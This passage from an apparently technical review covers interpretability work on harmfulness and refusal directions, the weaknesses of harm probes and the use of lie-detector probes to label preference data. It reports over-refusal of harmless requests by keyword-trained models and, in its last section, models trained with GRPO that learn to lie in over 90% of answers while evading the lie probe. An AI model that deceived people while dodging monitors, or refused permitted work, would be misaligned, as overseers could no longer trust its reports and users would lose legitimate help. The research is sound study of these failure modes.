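Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a "reply inversion" task, in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different answers. The prompt states, for example, that a user wants to make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

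For the cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". The first result is expected if the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word models use to refuse.

The same task with a bomb in place of the cake is more informative about the refusal direction. The model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever the question means.

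A reader of the forum summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The authors replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words. They left open whether models have a higher-level concept of declining. Rewarding activity along the refusal direction might therefore make a model produce more refusal phrases without improving its decisions about when to use them.

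The effect of the harmfulness direction also needs more replication. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the steering on newer models and changed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. An initial test on Llama-3.1-8B changed 23%, but a later test with a standard steering strength and random directions as a control changed none.

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1. As with truth probes, two directions with a low cosine similarity may still classify requests the same way. The models' mistakes and the reply inversion task are better evidence that these two directions classify requests differently.

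### One harmfulness direction or several

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. This makes sense if the refusal direction mainly produces refusal phrases. A model can use "I can't help with that" for fraud, weapons and hate speech, although recognising each of them requires different knowledge. The greater uniformity of refusal directions is therefore not evidence that the model has a single concept of harm.

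They suggest, but did not test, that this difference may help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to accept unsafe requests in one area starts to behave badly in others. If fine-tuning on one category weakens a refusal signal that all categories share, the model could become less likely to refuse requests in the other categories, even though its representations of those harms stay the same.

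In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found evidence that harm is represented in a more unified way. They trained a separate probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 categories of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions.

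However, they compared all 55 categories with the same ten harmless prompts, which builds similarity into the result. Each probe direction can be written roughly as

$$w_k = c + e_k$$

where $c$ separates harmful prompts in general from those ten harmless ones, and $e_k$ is specific to category $k$. Suppose that $c$ has length 5, each $e_k$ has length 1, and all of them are perpendicular. Then $c$ accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the total squared length, even though every category has a component of its own. And $c$ includes any other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their style.

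Each category had only ten harmful prompts, so the probes may also have missed most of what distinguishes one harm from another. Shah and colleagues erased each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were still highly accurate, so the harmful prompts evidently differ from the harmless ones along more than one direction.

In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama, Pace and Pacchiardi (2026) computed a direction for each of seven categories of harm by taking differences of means, with up to 1,000 prompts per category. They did this at 39 stages of training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons were fairly similar. Those for hate speech and discrimination were further away, and the direction for privacy violations was the furthest.

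Some of this arrangement was already visible before the model had learned anything, so it must partly reflect wording in the datasets. But the categories did not merge into one direction at any later stage. As with truth, there seems to be a shared component and several narrower ones. A harmfulness direction fitted mostly to examples of violence and crime could therefore measure privacy violations poorly, and training on that direction might barely affect them.

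### What post-training adds

If a pretrained model already recognises harmful requests, post-training may only have to teach it how to respond. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tested this on 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

They measured recognition with linear probes. For refusal, they chose a set of words typical of refusals and a set typical of compliance. They then converted activations at each layer into next-word probabilities and calculated

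$$\text{refusal evidence} = \log \frac{P(\text{refusal words})}{P(\text{compliance words})}$$

Each layer of these models has an attention step followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A step's contribution is the change in refusal evidence from before the step to after it. If an MLP changes the odds of refusal words from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, it adds $\log 16 \approx 2.8$. Weng and colleagues averaged the contributions for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones, to remove any general tendency to refuse.

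Post-training did not systematically improve the probes' ability to recognise harm. But the MLPs' contribution to refusing harmful requests rose in all 18 pairs and became more concentrated in late layers. The last quarter of each network supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions before post-training and 64% afterwards.

A pretrained model has little reason to begin a reply with a refusal, so some increase in refusal words after post-training is unsurprising. Because the assistants used a chat template, Weng and colleagues were also comparing different prompts and token positions before and after post-training. The increase remained when they used identical inputs for six of the pairs. The lack of improvement in recognition is more informative for training, because it suggests that ordinary feedback on outputs mostly changes how a model responds to harm it could already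 detect.

Recognising harm and deciding to refuse also remain separate while a model is reasoning. In six Qwen models that can write out their reasoning before answering, probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning. The contribution to refusal stayed weak until just before the answer, then rose sharply. A developer who read only the refusal signal during the reasoning could miss a harmful request that a harm probe would have detected.

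Maruyama and colleagues' steering results support the same conclusion. When they added harmfulness directions to the finished OLMo model, directions taken from late in pretraining had a modest effect on refusal, while those taken after post-training had a much larger one. Steering towards harmlessness lowered refusal only slightly with either set of directions, so harmfulness is probably one of several things that affect refusal.

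### Moral judgement and refusal in OLMo-3

Recognising a harmful request is only part of moral judgement, which also covers matters such as promises, fairness and greed. In a preprint, Reblitz-Richardson asked how much of a model's moral knowledge contributes to its decision to refuse. The main experiments used OLMo-3-7B.

Reblitz-Richardson first computed a difference-of-means direction between moral and neutral examples in each of three datasets: short stories about people's actions, fables, and one-line descriptions of everyday behaviour. The three directions span a "moral subspace", which contains every direction that can be made by combining them.

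After 1,000 training steps, these directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to their form at the end of pretraining, and it later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, lowered the similarity to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees. The later stages barely changed it. Maruyama and colleagues also saw the largest single change in their harmfulness directions during supervised fine-tuning.

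The refusal direction seems to form much later in training. Reblitz-Richardson found a direction in the pretrained model that separated harmful from harmless requests at the corresponding token, but its cosine similarity to the finished model's refusal direction was only 0.155. The preprint contrasts this with 0.999 for the moral subspace. A fairer comparison is with 0.757, which also measures similarity across post-training, and the difference is still large.

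To test whether the model uses this moral content when it decides to refuse, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 42 pairs of similar requests with opposite moral verdicts. One request might ask for help embezzling from an employer, for instance, and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly. The experiment took what attention heads wrote into the activation for one request and replaced part of it with what they wrote for the other:

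$$a' = a_1 + P_k(a_2 - a_1)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the heads' outputs for the two requests, and $P_k$ keeps only the part of their difference that lies along $k$ moral directions. Replacing the whole output changes both the refusal reading and a separate reading of the model's moral judgement. The table gives the share of each change that the partial replacement reproduced.

| Moral directions replaced | Moral judgement | Refusal |
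|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Including more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three directions. Replacing a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as any of the moral subspaces. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a harm signal and does not depend on most of what the model represents about morality.

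The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. If one harm direction reproduces a third of the effect, the other two thirds must come from something the experiment does not identify. That could include other aspects of harm, or features of the requests unrelated to harm.

The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal figure with 16 directions runs from 0.13 to 0.41, which excludes the 0.66 for judgement. But a direct test of the difference between the two gave an interval that includes zero. OLMo-3 rarely refuses on these topics, so the results mostly concern changes in an internal reading, which may not match changes in the model's behaviour.

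Results differed in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so refusal appears to depend on moral content broadly. Weakening refusal in Llama also reduced its accuracy at moral judgement from 0.75 to 0.60, whereas in OLMo-3 judgement barely changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral subspace reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for a single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal depended on as much moral content as judgement did.

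Training on the same target may therefore have different effects in different models. In OLMo-3, a developer could probably strengthen refusal without affecting much of the model's moral judgement, or damage that judgement without changing refusal. In Llama, changing either might affect the other.

### The same harm in different languages

Translation is a good way to test whether a direction depends on wording, because most of the words change while the request stays the same. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six that are much rarer on the web, including Yoruba and Khmer. They still answered most harmless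 requests in those six languages, so a general failure to understand instructions does not explain the lower refusal rate.

Aziz and colleagues fitted a direction to harmful and harmless requests in the ten common languages and applied it to the rest. It usually ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, even where refusal was rare, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful requests scored lower in the rarer languages, so a threshold suited to English would miss many harmful requests there.

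Researchers adjusted a classifier using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rarer language, then used it to decide when to steer a model towards or away from refusal. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. The models therefore already contained much of the information needed.

Aziz and colleagues call their direction a harmfulness direction, but they read it at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal encoded. The direction may mix harmfulness with refusal, so the lower scores could partly reflect a weaker tendency to refuse.

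Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated recognising harm from refusing more clearly in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. They measured harm in the user's request and refusal at the point where the model gave its verdict. In the middle of the network, the harm directions for five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.90 to the English direction. The change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer.

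Even so, the harm direction affected refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step of writing a reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. Adding the harm direction at only one step had no lasting effect on the output, so the model seems to turn recognition into refusal gradually as it writes.

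These results make it unlikely that harm directions depend mainly on particular words. But the topic and other surface cues could survive translation. A direction that detected talk of explosives or fraud would also work in Tamil. Kompella and Mahajan reduced this risk by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a probe could detect harm in Llama-3.1-8B even when the harmful and harmless prompts were worded so similarly that a classifier based on surface features performed close to chance.

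### How this compares with the human concept of harm

People usually judge a harmful act by who gets hurt, how badly, and whether there is a good reason for it. The labels used to find most harmfulness directions record only whether a request belongs to a category that a model should decline. For example, the 55 categories that Shah and colleagues used include tax planning. An assistant may have good reason to be careful with tax advice, but a request for it need not involve hurting anyone.

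There is little evidence on severity. Reblitz-Richardson wrote requests of increasing severity, from drawing up a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. OLMo-3 refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of the harmful requests at successive levels, so its refusals hardly depended on severity. These rates don't show whether its harmfulness direction depended on severity, because a model can represent one crime as worse than another and still answer both requests.

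Llama refuses such requests more often, and its refusals draw on more moral content. Reblitz-Richardson also fitted directions to differences in the severity of harm, but these overlapped with that moral content about as little as directions fitted to positive and negative sentiment did. Llama's refusals therefore do not seem to depend mainly on a measure of how bad the harm would be.

Justification is even harder to test. The embezzlement pair changes both the purpose of the request and the act, so a model could tell the two apart from the act alone. A better pair would keep the act and the property damage the same, such as breaking a car window to rescue a child and breaking it to steal a bag. A direction for harm could reasonably give both similar scores, but a direction for whether the assistant should help ought to separate them.

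Reblitz-Richardson proposes training models so that refusal draws on the same directions as moral judgement. That could help a model distinguish a rescuer from a thief, but only if those directions respond to reasons as well as to moral subject matter. The directions were found by comparing stories that had a moral with neutral ones, and a direction can separate the two just by detecting whether a moral is present.

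## Harm probes that respond to wording

Most harm probes learn from a dataset of harmful requests and a dataset of harmless ones, written by different people for different purposes. The two sets may therefore differ in phrasing, length or punctuation as well as in harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a common set of ordinary ones, and found that final punctuation alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99.

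Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that harm probes mostly detect patterns in wording. They make a strong case against the usual way of training these probes, but a much weaker case against the idea that models represent harm.

### High scores that did not transfer

Wang and colleagues studied seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on last-layer activations at the final token of each prompt, using one harmful and one harmless dataset. Its accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets.

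They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or Forbidden Questions, and tested them on other datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share of requests it flagged, which ranged from 0% to 43%. The table shows these results for three of the models, along with the share of harmless requests from another dataset, Dolly, that the same probes flagged.

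| Model | Harmful training set | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Forbidden Questions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Forbidden Questions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
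| Qwen2.5 14B | Forbidden Questions | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

A badly placed threshold could explain some of the missed requests, but probably not all, because in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

Sentence form may be the cause. Forbidden Questions consists of questions, while most Alpaca prompts are commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe could separate the two sets by flagging questions, but it would then miss AdvBench, which consists of commands, and flag harmless questions in Dolly, such as those about hardwood and softwood.

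Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases and have no access to the model. These were 84–100% accurate, and usually above 95%, when tested on the same datasets they were trained on. High accuracy on a familiar dataset is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harm. The probes may not rely on the same words as naive Bayes, though, because two different methods can both score close to 100% on an easy test.

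### Harmless requests in a harmful style

A more direct test keeps the style of a harmful request and removes the harm. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in four harmful datasets while preserving grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original datasets correctly labelled only 8–37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless.

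GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless, cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The table shows the results for AdvBench.

| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Since the cleaned and paraphrased prompts mean the same thing, only their wording can explain the difference. But Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the original harmful prompts as a control. If the probes still flagged those prompts after paraphrasing, they would be detecting harm as well as wording. If they didn't, anyone could get a harmful request past them by rewording it. Some cleaned prompts are also odd. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes", which is harmless but unlike anything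 in Alpaca.

Individual words mattered too. The probes flagged 40–80% of the safe questions in XSTest, a dataset of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary.

### Whether the fault lies in the probe or the model

Wang and colleagues checked whether a different layer or classifier would help. They trained probes on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval at the first, middle and last layers of three models. The probes caught only 23–46% of AdvBench prompts. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on cleaned prompts. Models without post-training gave similar results to chat models.

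The paper concludes that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". Its checks don't support this, because none of them changed the kind of training data. Suppose a model represented harm perfectly in one coordinate, as 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful, and style in another, as 0 for Alpaca and 3 for AdvBench. The difference of means between the two datasets is (1, 3), and the threshold halfway between their mean scores along this direction is 5.

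| Request | Activation (harm, style) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AdvBench | (1, 3) | 10 | Harmful |
| From Alpaca | (0, 0) | 0 | Harmless |
| Cleaned AdvBench | (0, 3) | 9 | Harmful |
| Harmful, in Alpaca's style | (1, 0) | 1 | Harmless |

This probe makes both kinds of error that Wang and colleagues observed, even though the model's own harm coordinate is always right. If the training set included equal numbers of all four kinds of request, the difference of means would be (1, 0), and the probe would make no errors.

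Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations and found that harmful and cleaned prompts clustered together. But the plots used principal component analysis, and harm may lie along a less prominent direction, as sentiment did in the movie reviews that ended in "Banana" or "Shed".

Three of the models were 96.5–100% accurate when asked directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were malicious. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. But they did not ask the models about the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so the models' answers might also depend partly on wording.

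Asking a model to classify the user's message can make a probe more reliable. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added such an instruction and read the activation at its end. In Gemma 4 12B, this raised the AUROC on sources left out of training from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama and Qwen models already scored 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" for ranking prompts. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harm itself.

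### What a fair test needs

To show that a probe detects harm, a study would need matched pairs of prompts, several data sources, a baseline that uses only the wording, and a causal check.

Matched pairs share their vocabulary and sentence form but differ in harm. For example, XSTest pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Such pairs are useful in training as well as testing because they stop the wording from predicting the label. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that training on pairs made probes much more robust in a pilot study. It also reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes from 1.0 to below 0.10, largely reversing their ranking.

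Strong transfer is hard to interpret without matched pairs. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation and fitted a direction to 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca. The direction separated HarmBench from the safe XSTest questions with an average AUROC of 0.98 across 12 small models. HarmBench may resemble AdvBench in style more than it resembles XSTest, which could explain the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues. Llorente-Saguer did not compare the safe XSTest questions with their harmful counterparts or include a baseline that used only the words.

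Training a probe on several datasets makes it harder for the probe to succeed by recognising just one of them, and testing it on a dataset left out of training shows whether it relies on recognising the datasets it was trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing.

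The probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when those sets were left out of its training data. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on the same model caught at most 42% and 29%. Both studies used last-layer activations, so the wider range of training data probably accounts for much of the improvement. But a classifier could still identify a prompt's source from its activation 89% of the time, and seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets failed to close the gap. Reading the last token before the reply raised the share of HarmBench caught to 65%, though the probe may then be detecting refusal.

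Adding harmless examples from the same field may not be enough either. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes meant to detect help with chemical and biological weapons. Earlier probes, though trained on plenty of harmless scientific text, still raised false alarms over technical terms because a few high-scoring tokens could trigger them. Requiring evidence from several stretches of text raised the true positive rate by about 36% at a false positive rate of 1%. The new probes also worked on models trained to converse in ciphers, with an AUROC of about 0.99. Probes can therefore detect something beyond the literal spelling, though it could still be the decoded vocabulary.

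A wording-only baseline shows how much of a probe's score the text alone could explain, as it did for truth probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, by Lee and Kondor, reports that word-count classifiers do well on some safety benchmarks but much worse when the test prompts lack the training keywords or the two classes have matched wording. Garg proposes measuring how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score a probe closes:

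$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides the numbers for such a comparison. The probes were trained on XSTest and tested there on types of prompt they had not seen. A further test used OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench.

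| Base model | XSTest AUROC | Gap closed | OR-Bench AUROC | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 55% | 0.747 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 66% | 0.669 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 63% | 0.702 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 75% | 0.840 | 56% |

The XSTest results are good evidence that these probes detect more than vocabulary, since alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage over wording nearly disappears for Llama. The probes also flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless requests, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the flagged requests may be mislabeled.

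Thresholds also transferred poorly. One that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A fair test should therefore report AUROC alongside accuracy.

Tsatsos comes closest to a fair test but has no causal check, such as the reply inversion task that Zhao and colleagues used.

### Using such a probe in training

If a developer used the Gemma 3 27B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval to decide which requests a model should refuse, they would train the model to answer 835 of 1,000 HarmBench requests and refuse 208 of 1,000 harmless Dolly requests. Labelling more prompts with the same probe would only reinforce these errors.

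On Llama 3.1 8B, paraphrasing cleaned AdvBench prompts without changing their meaning reduced the share that the harm probe flagged from 79% to 4%. If a probe that scored the model's own replies were as sensitive to wording, the model could earn a better score by rewording a harmful answer.

Ordinary training may do less damage to a harm probe. Tsatsos applied probes from base models to chat and reasoning models built from them, and the AUROC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03, even though the harm direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the training had not rewarded those models for changing their probe scores.

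Training can teach a model to react to keywords even when no probe is involved. *The Autonomy Tax (2026)* tested models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they process. One of them, StruQ, wrongly refused about 70% of harmless tasks that contained words such as "ignore", "override" or "bypass". Another, SecAlign, had learned from pairs of good and bad responses that included harmless security documents. It refused only 3–7% of such tasks in general contexts, but 45–65% when they concerned security. For example, it would override a timeout setting but not explain how to bypass certificate checks in a development environment. The extra examples had taught it a narrower keyword rule. A developer who adds harmless examples to a probe's training data should therefore also test the probe on harmless combinations of words and topics that the data does not contain.

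## Using a lie detector to label training data

A developer could use a lie probe to help decide which answers a model learns from, but the model may learn to tell lies that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this method in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Using the same kind of probe, they trained some models that lied less than before and others that lied in more than 90% of their answers, with nearly all of those lies scoring below the probe's threshold.

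### Paired answers and a probe to check them

Cundy and Gleave used commercial language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. In each one, the system prompt gives the assistant several facts, including something sensitive, and a user asks about it. Every conversation comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the facts in the conversation, so nobody has to establish what the model believes.

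The lie detector is a linear probe on the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the answer, and its AUROC was 0.993. Five percent of the conversations were used to train the probe and set its threshold, and another 5% served as a test set. The rest provided 58,500 pairs of answers for training the model.

The labelling scheme imitates a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers can't spot lies and tend to prefer them to the truth. Expensive labellers do spot lies, but the developer can't afford to have them check everything. So the probe reads each answer first, and any answer it flags goes to an expensive labeller. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller by giving each answer a reward $R$ and choosing the preferred answer at random, with

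$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

| Answer | Reward | Chance of being preferred to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lie that the probe misses | 2 | 73% |
| Truthful answer | 1 | |
| Lie that the probe flags | −1 | 12% |

Cundy and Gleave give the last figure as 5%, but their formula gives $1/(1+e^2)$, or 12%, for a gap of 2 between the rewards. In their summary of the work, *Avoiding AI Deception*, the truth is chosen over a detected lie 88% of the time, which agrees with the formula.

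Cundy and Gleave use the probe only for labelling, so it influences the model indirectly, and the expensive labellers correct its false alarms. The labels still depend partly on the probe's readings, so training can reward the model for evading it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a version for toxic text that uses only the probe's scores to choose the preferred answer in each pair.

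The main attraction of a lie detector is that it lowers the cost of finding lies. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and a probe trained on only 300 lies catches 80% of lies while flagging 5% of truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave calculate that training this probe and reviewing the answers it flags would take about 18,000 expensive labels for 120,000 answers. If the developer instead labeled 18,000 answers at random, they would check only 15% of the lies.

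### When a lie should pay

Let $q$ be the probe's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. A model that can't tell which of its lies the probe will catch earns 2 with probability $1-q$ and −1 with probability $q$, so its expected reward for lying is

$$2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q$$

The truth gets a reward of 1, so a lie has a higher expected reward only if $q$ is below 1/3. In the cost example, random checks give $q = 0.15$ and a lie has an expected reward of 1.55. With the probe, $q = 0.8$ and the expected reward for a lie falls to −0.4. The threshold is similar if we count labels instead of rewards, because the labels favour the lie in more than half of the pairs only if $q$ is below about 0.38.

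Comparing expected rewards can predict quite well whether training makes a model dishonest. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward $b$, even if the function had a bug. Answering "buggy" earned $r$, but only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed, which it did with probability $p$. On a buggy function, honesty therefore has the higher expected reward when $pr > b$. They also tested models on logic puzzles and on whether they attempt school mathematics or say "I don't know". Across the three tasks, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. Runs that started below it usually did, unless the model got better at the honest task quickly enough to cross the threshold during training.

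In that experiment, every bluff earned the same reward, so the model gained nothing by choosing among them. In DolusChat, however, the probe catches some lies and misses others. If a model can learn to tell only lies that the probe catches less than a third of the time, lying will earn more reward on average than honesty, no matter how many other lies the probe would catch.

### Learning from fixed pairs or from the model's own answers

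Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers to get a reference model. They then continued training it with one of two methods. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Pandey also used against sycophancy. DPO uses only the preferred and rejected answers already in the dataset, so the model doesn't generate its own answers during training.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains the model on its own answers. It needs a reward model, a second network trained on the labelled pairs to predict how much labellers would like an answer. The model being trained then writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely.

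Suppose four of the eight answers are truthful, two are lies of a kind that the probe catches, and two are lies of a kind that it misses. If the reward model has learned the rewards exactly, the average score is 0.75. The truthful answers score 0.25 above the average, the lies that the probe would catch score 1.75 below it, and the lies that it would miss score 1.25 above it. The four lies earn only 0.5 on average, less than the truthful answers, yet GRPO reinforces the lies that the probe would miss five times as strongly as the truthful answers. After many rounds, most of the model's remaining lies will be of the kind that the probe misses, and the average reward for its lies will have risen above 1.

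The probe is not used in this stage. The reward model must learn from the labels which lies the probe missed, and the model being trained gets information about the probe only through the reward model.

### Honest models and evasive ones

The table gives results for three of the trained models, each on 100 test prompts. The third and fourth columns follow from the formulas above.

| Method | Lies the probe caught in labelling | Expected reward of a random lie | Pairs labelled in favour of the lie | Lies after training |
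|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

Before this training, the Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, so two of the three runs made it more honest. In the middle row, the model lied almost every time, even though a random lie earned less reward than the truth and the labels mostly favoured the truth. Imitating the labels would have produced lies in about 38% of answers, so the model must have learned which kinds of lie escape the probe.

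GRPO models lied in over 85% of answers once $q$ fell below about 0.75, a threshold far above the break-even point of 1/3. The abruptness of the change matters more than its exact location, which Cundy and Gleave put between about 0.6 and 0.75 depending on the experiment. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the probe caught fewer lies and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned the overall preference for truth or lies without learning to target the lies the probe misses.

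GRPO and DPO had the same labelled pairs, so exploration probably accounts for much of the difference. GRPO scores eight of the model's own answers to each prompt, which allows a direct comparison between a lie that evades the detector and one that doesn't. DPO uses only one lie per prompt, so training has to separate the features that helped the lie evade detection from everything else in the conversation.

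Cundy and Gleave also trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences, as a stand-in for a more capable reward model. With this reward model, GRPO needed a more sensitive probe to produce honest models. When the probe detected about 60% of lies, the reward model recognised about 70% of the lies the probe missed. When the probe detected nearly all lies, the reward model recognised almost none of the missed ones, because it had seen too few of them to learn what they had in common.

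Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains the whole change. As the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the reward model's recognition of escaped lies rose only from 35% to 55%, while the trained model's lying rose from about 25% to 90%. The break-even calculation suggests one reason the effect could be so large. A lie becomes worth telling once the reward model gives it more than a two-thirds chance of escaping, so a small rise in that estimate can rank the lie above the truth, and GRPO then reinforces the lie at every step.

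### How the KL penalty kept some models honest

GRPO subtracts a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the reference model:

$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's output probabilities differ from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. Developers usually include this KL penalty to keep the text fluent. The reference model in this experiment seldom lied, so the penalty also discouraged lying.

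The formula implies that, at the optimum, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model tells an evasive lie 5% of the time and otherwise tells the truth, and the lie's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the lie grow about sevenfold, and the model lies in 28% of its answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow about 22,000-fold, and the model lies almost every time.

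The measured effect was similar in size. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, raising $\beta$ from near zero to 0.5 cut lying from a peak of 95% to about 25%. At the lowest values of $\beta$, nearly all the answers were evasive lies, and they became repetitive and formulaic. With a probe that caught about 91% of lies, changing $\beta$ made much less difference, probably because the reward model had not learned to favour evasive lies. Changing $\beta$ also made little difference to DPO.

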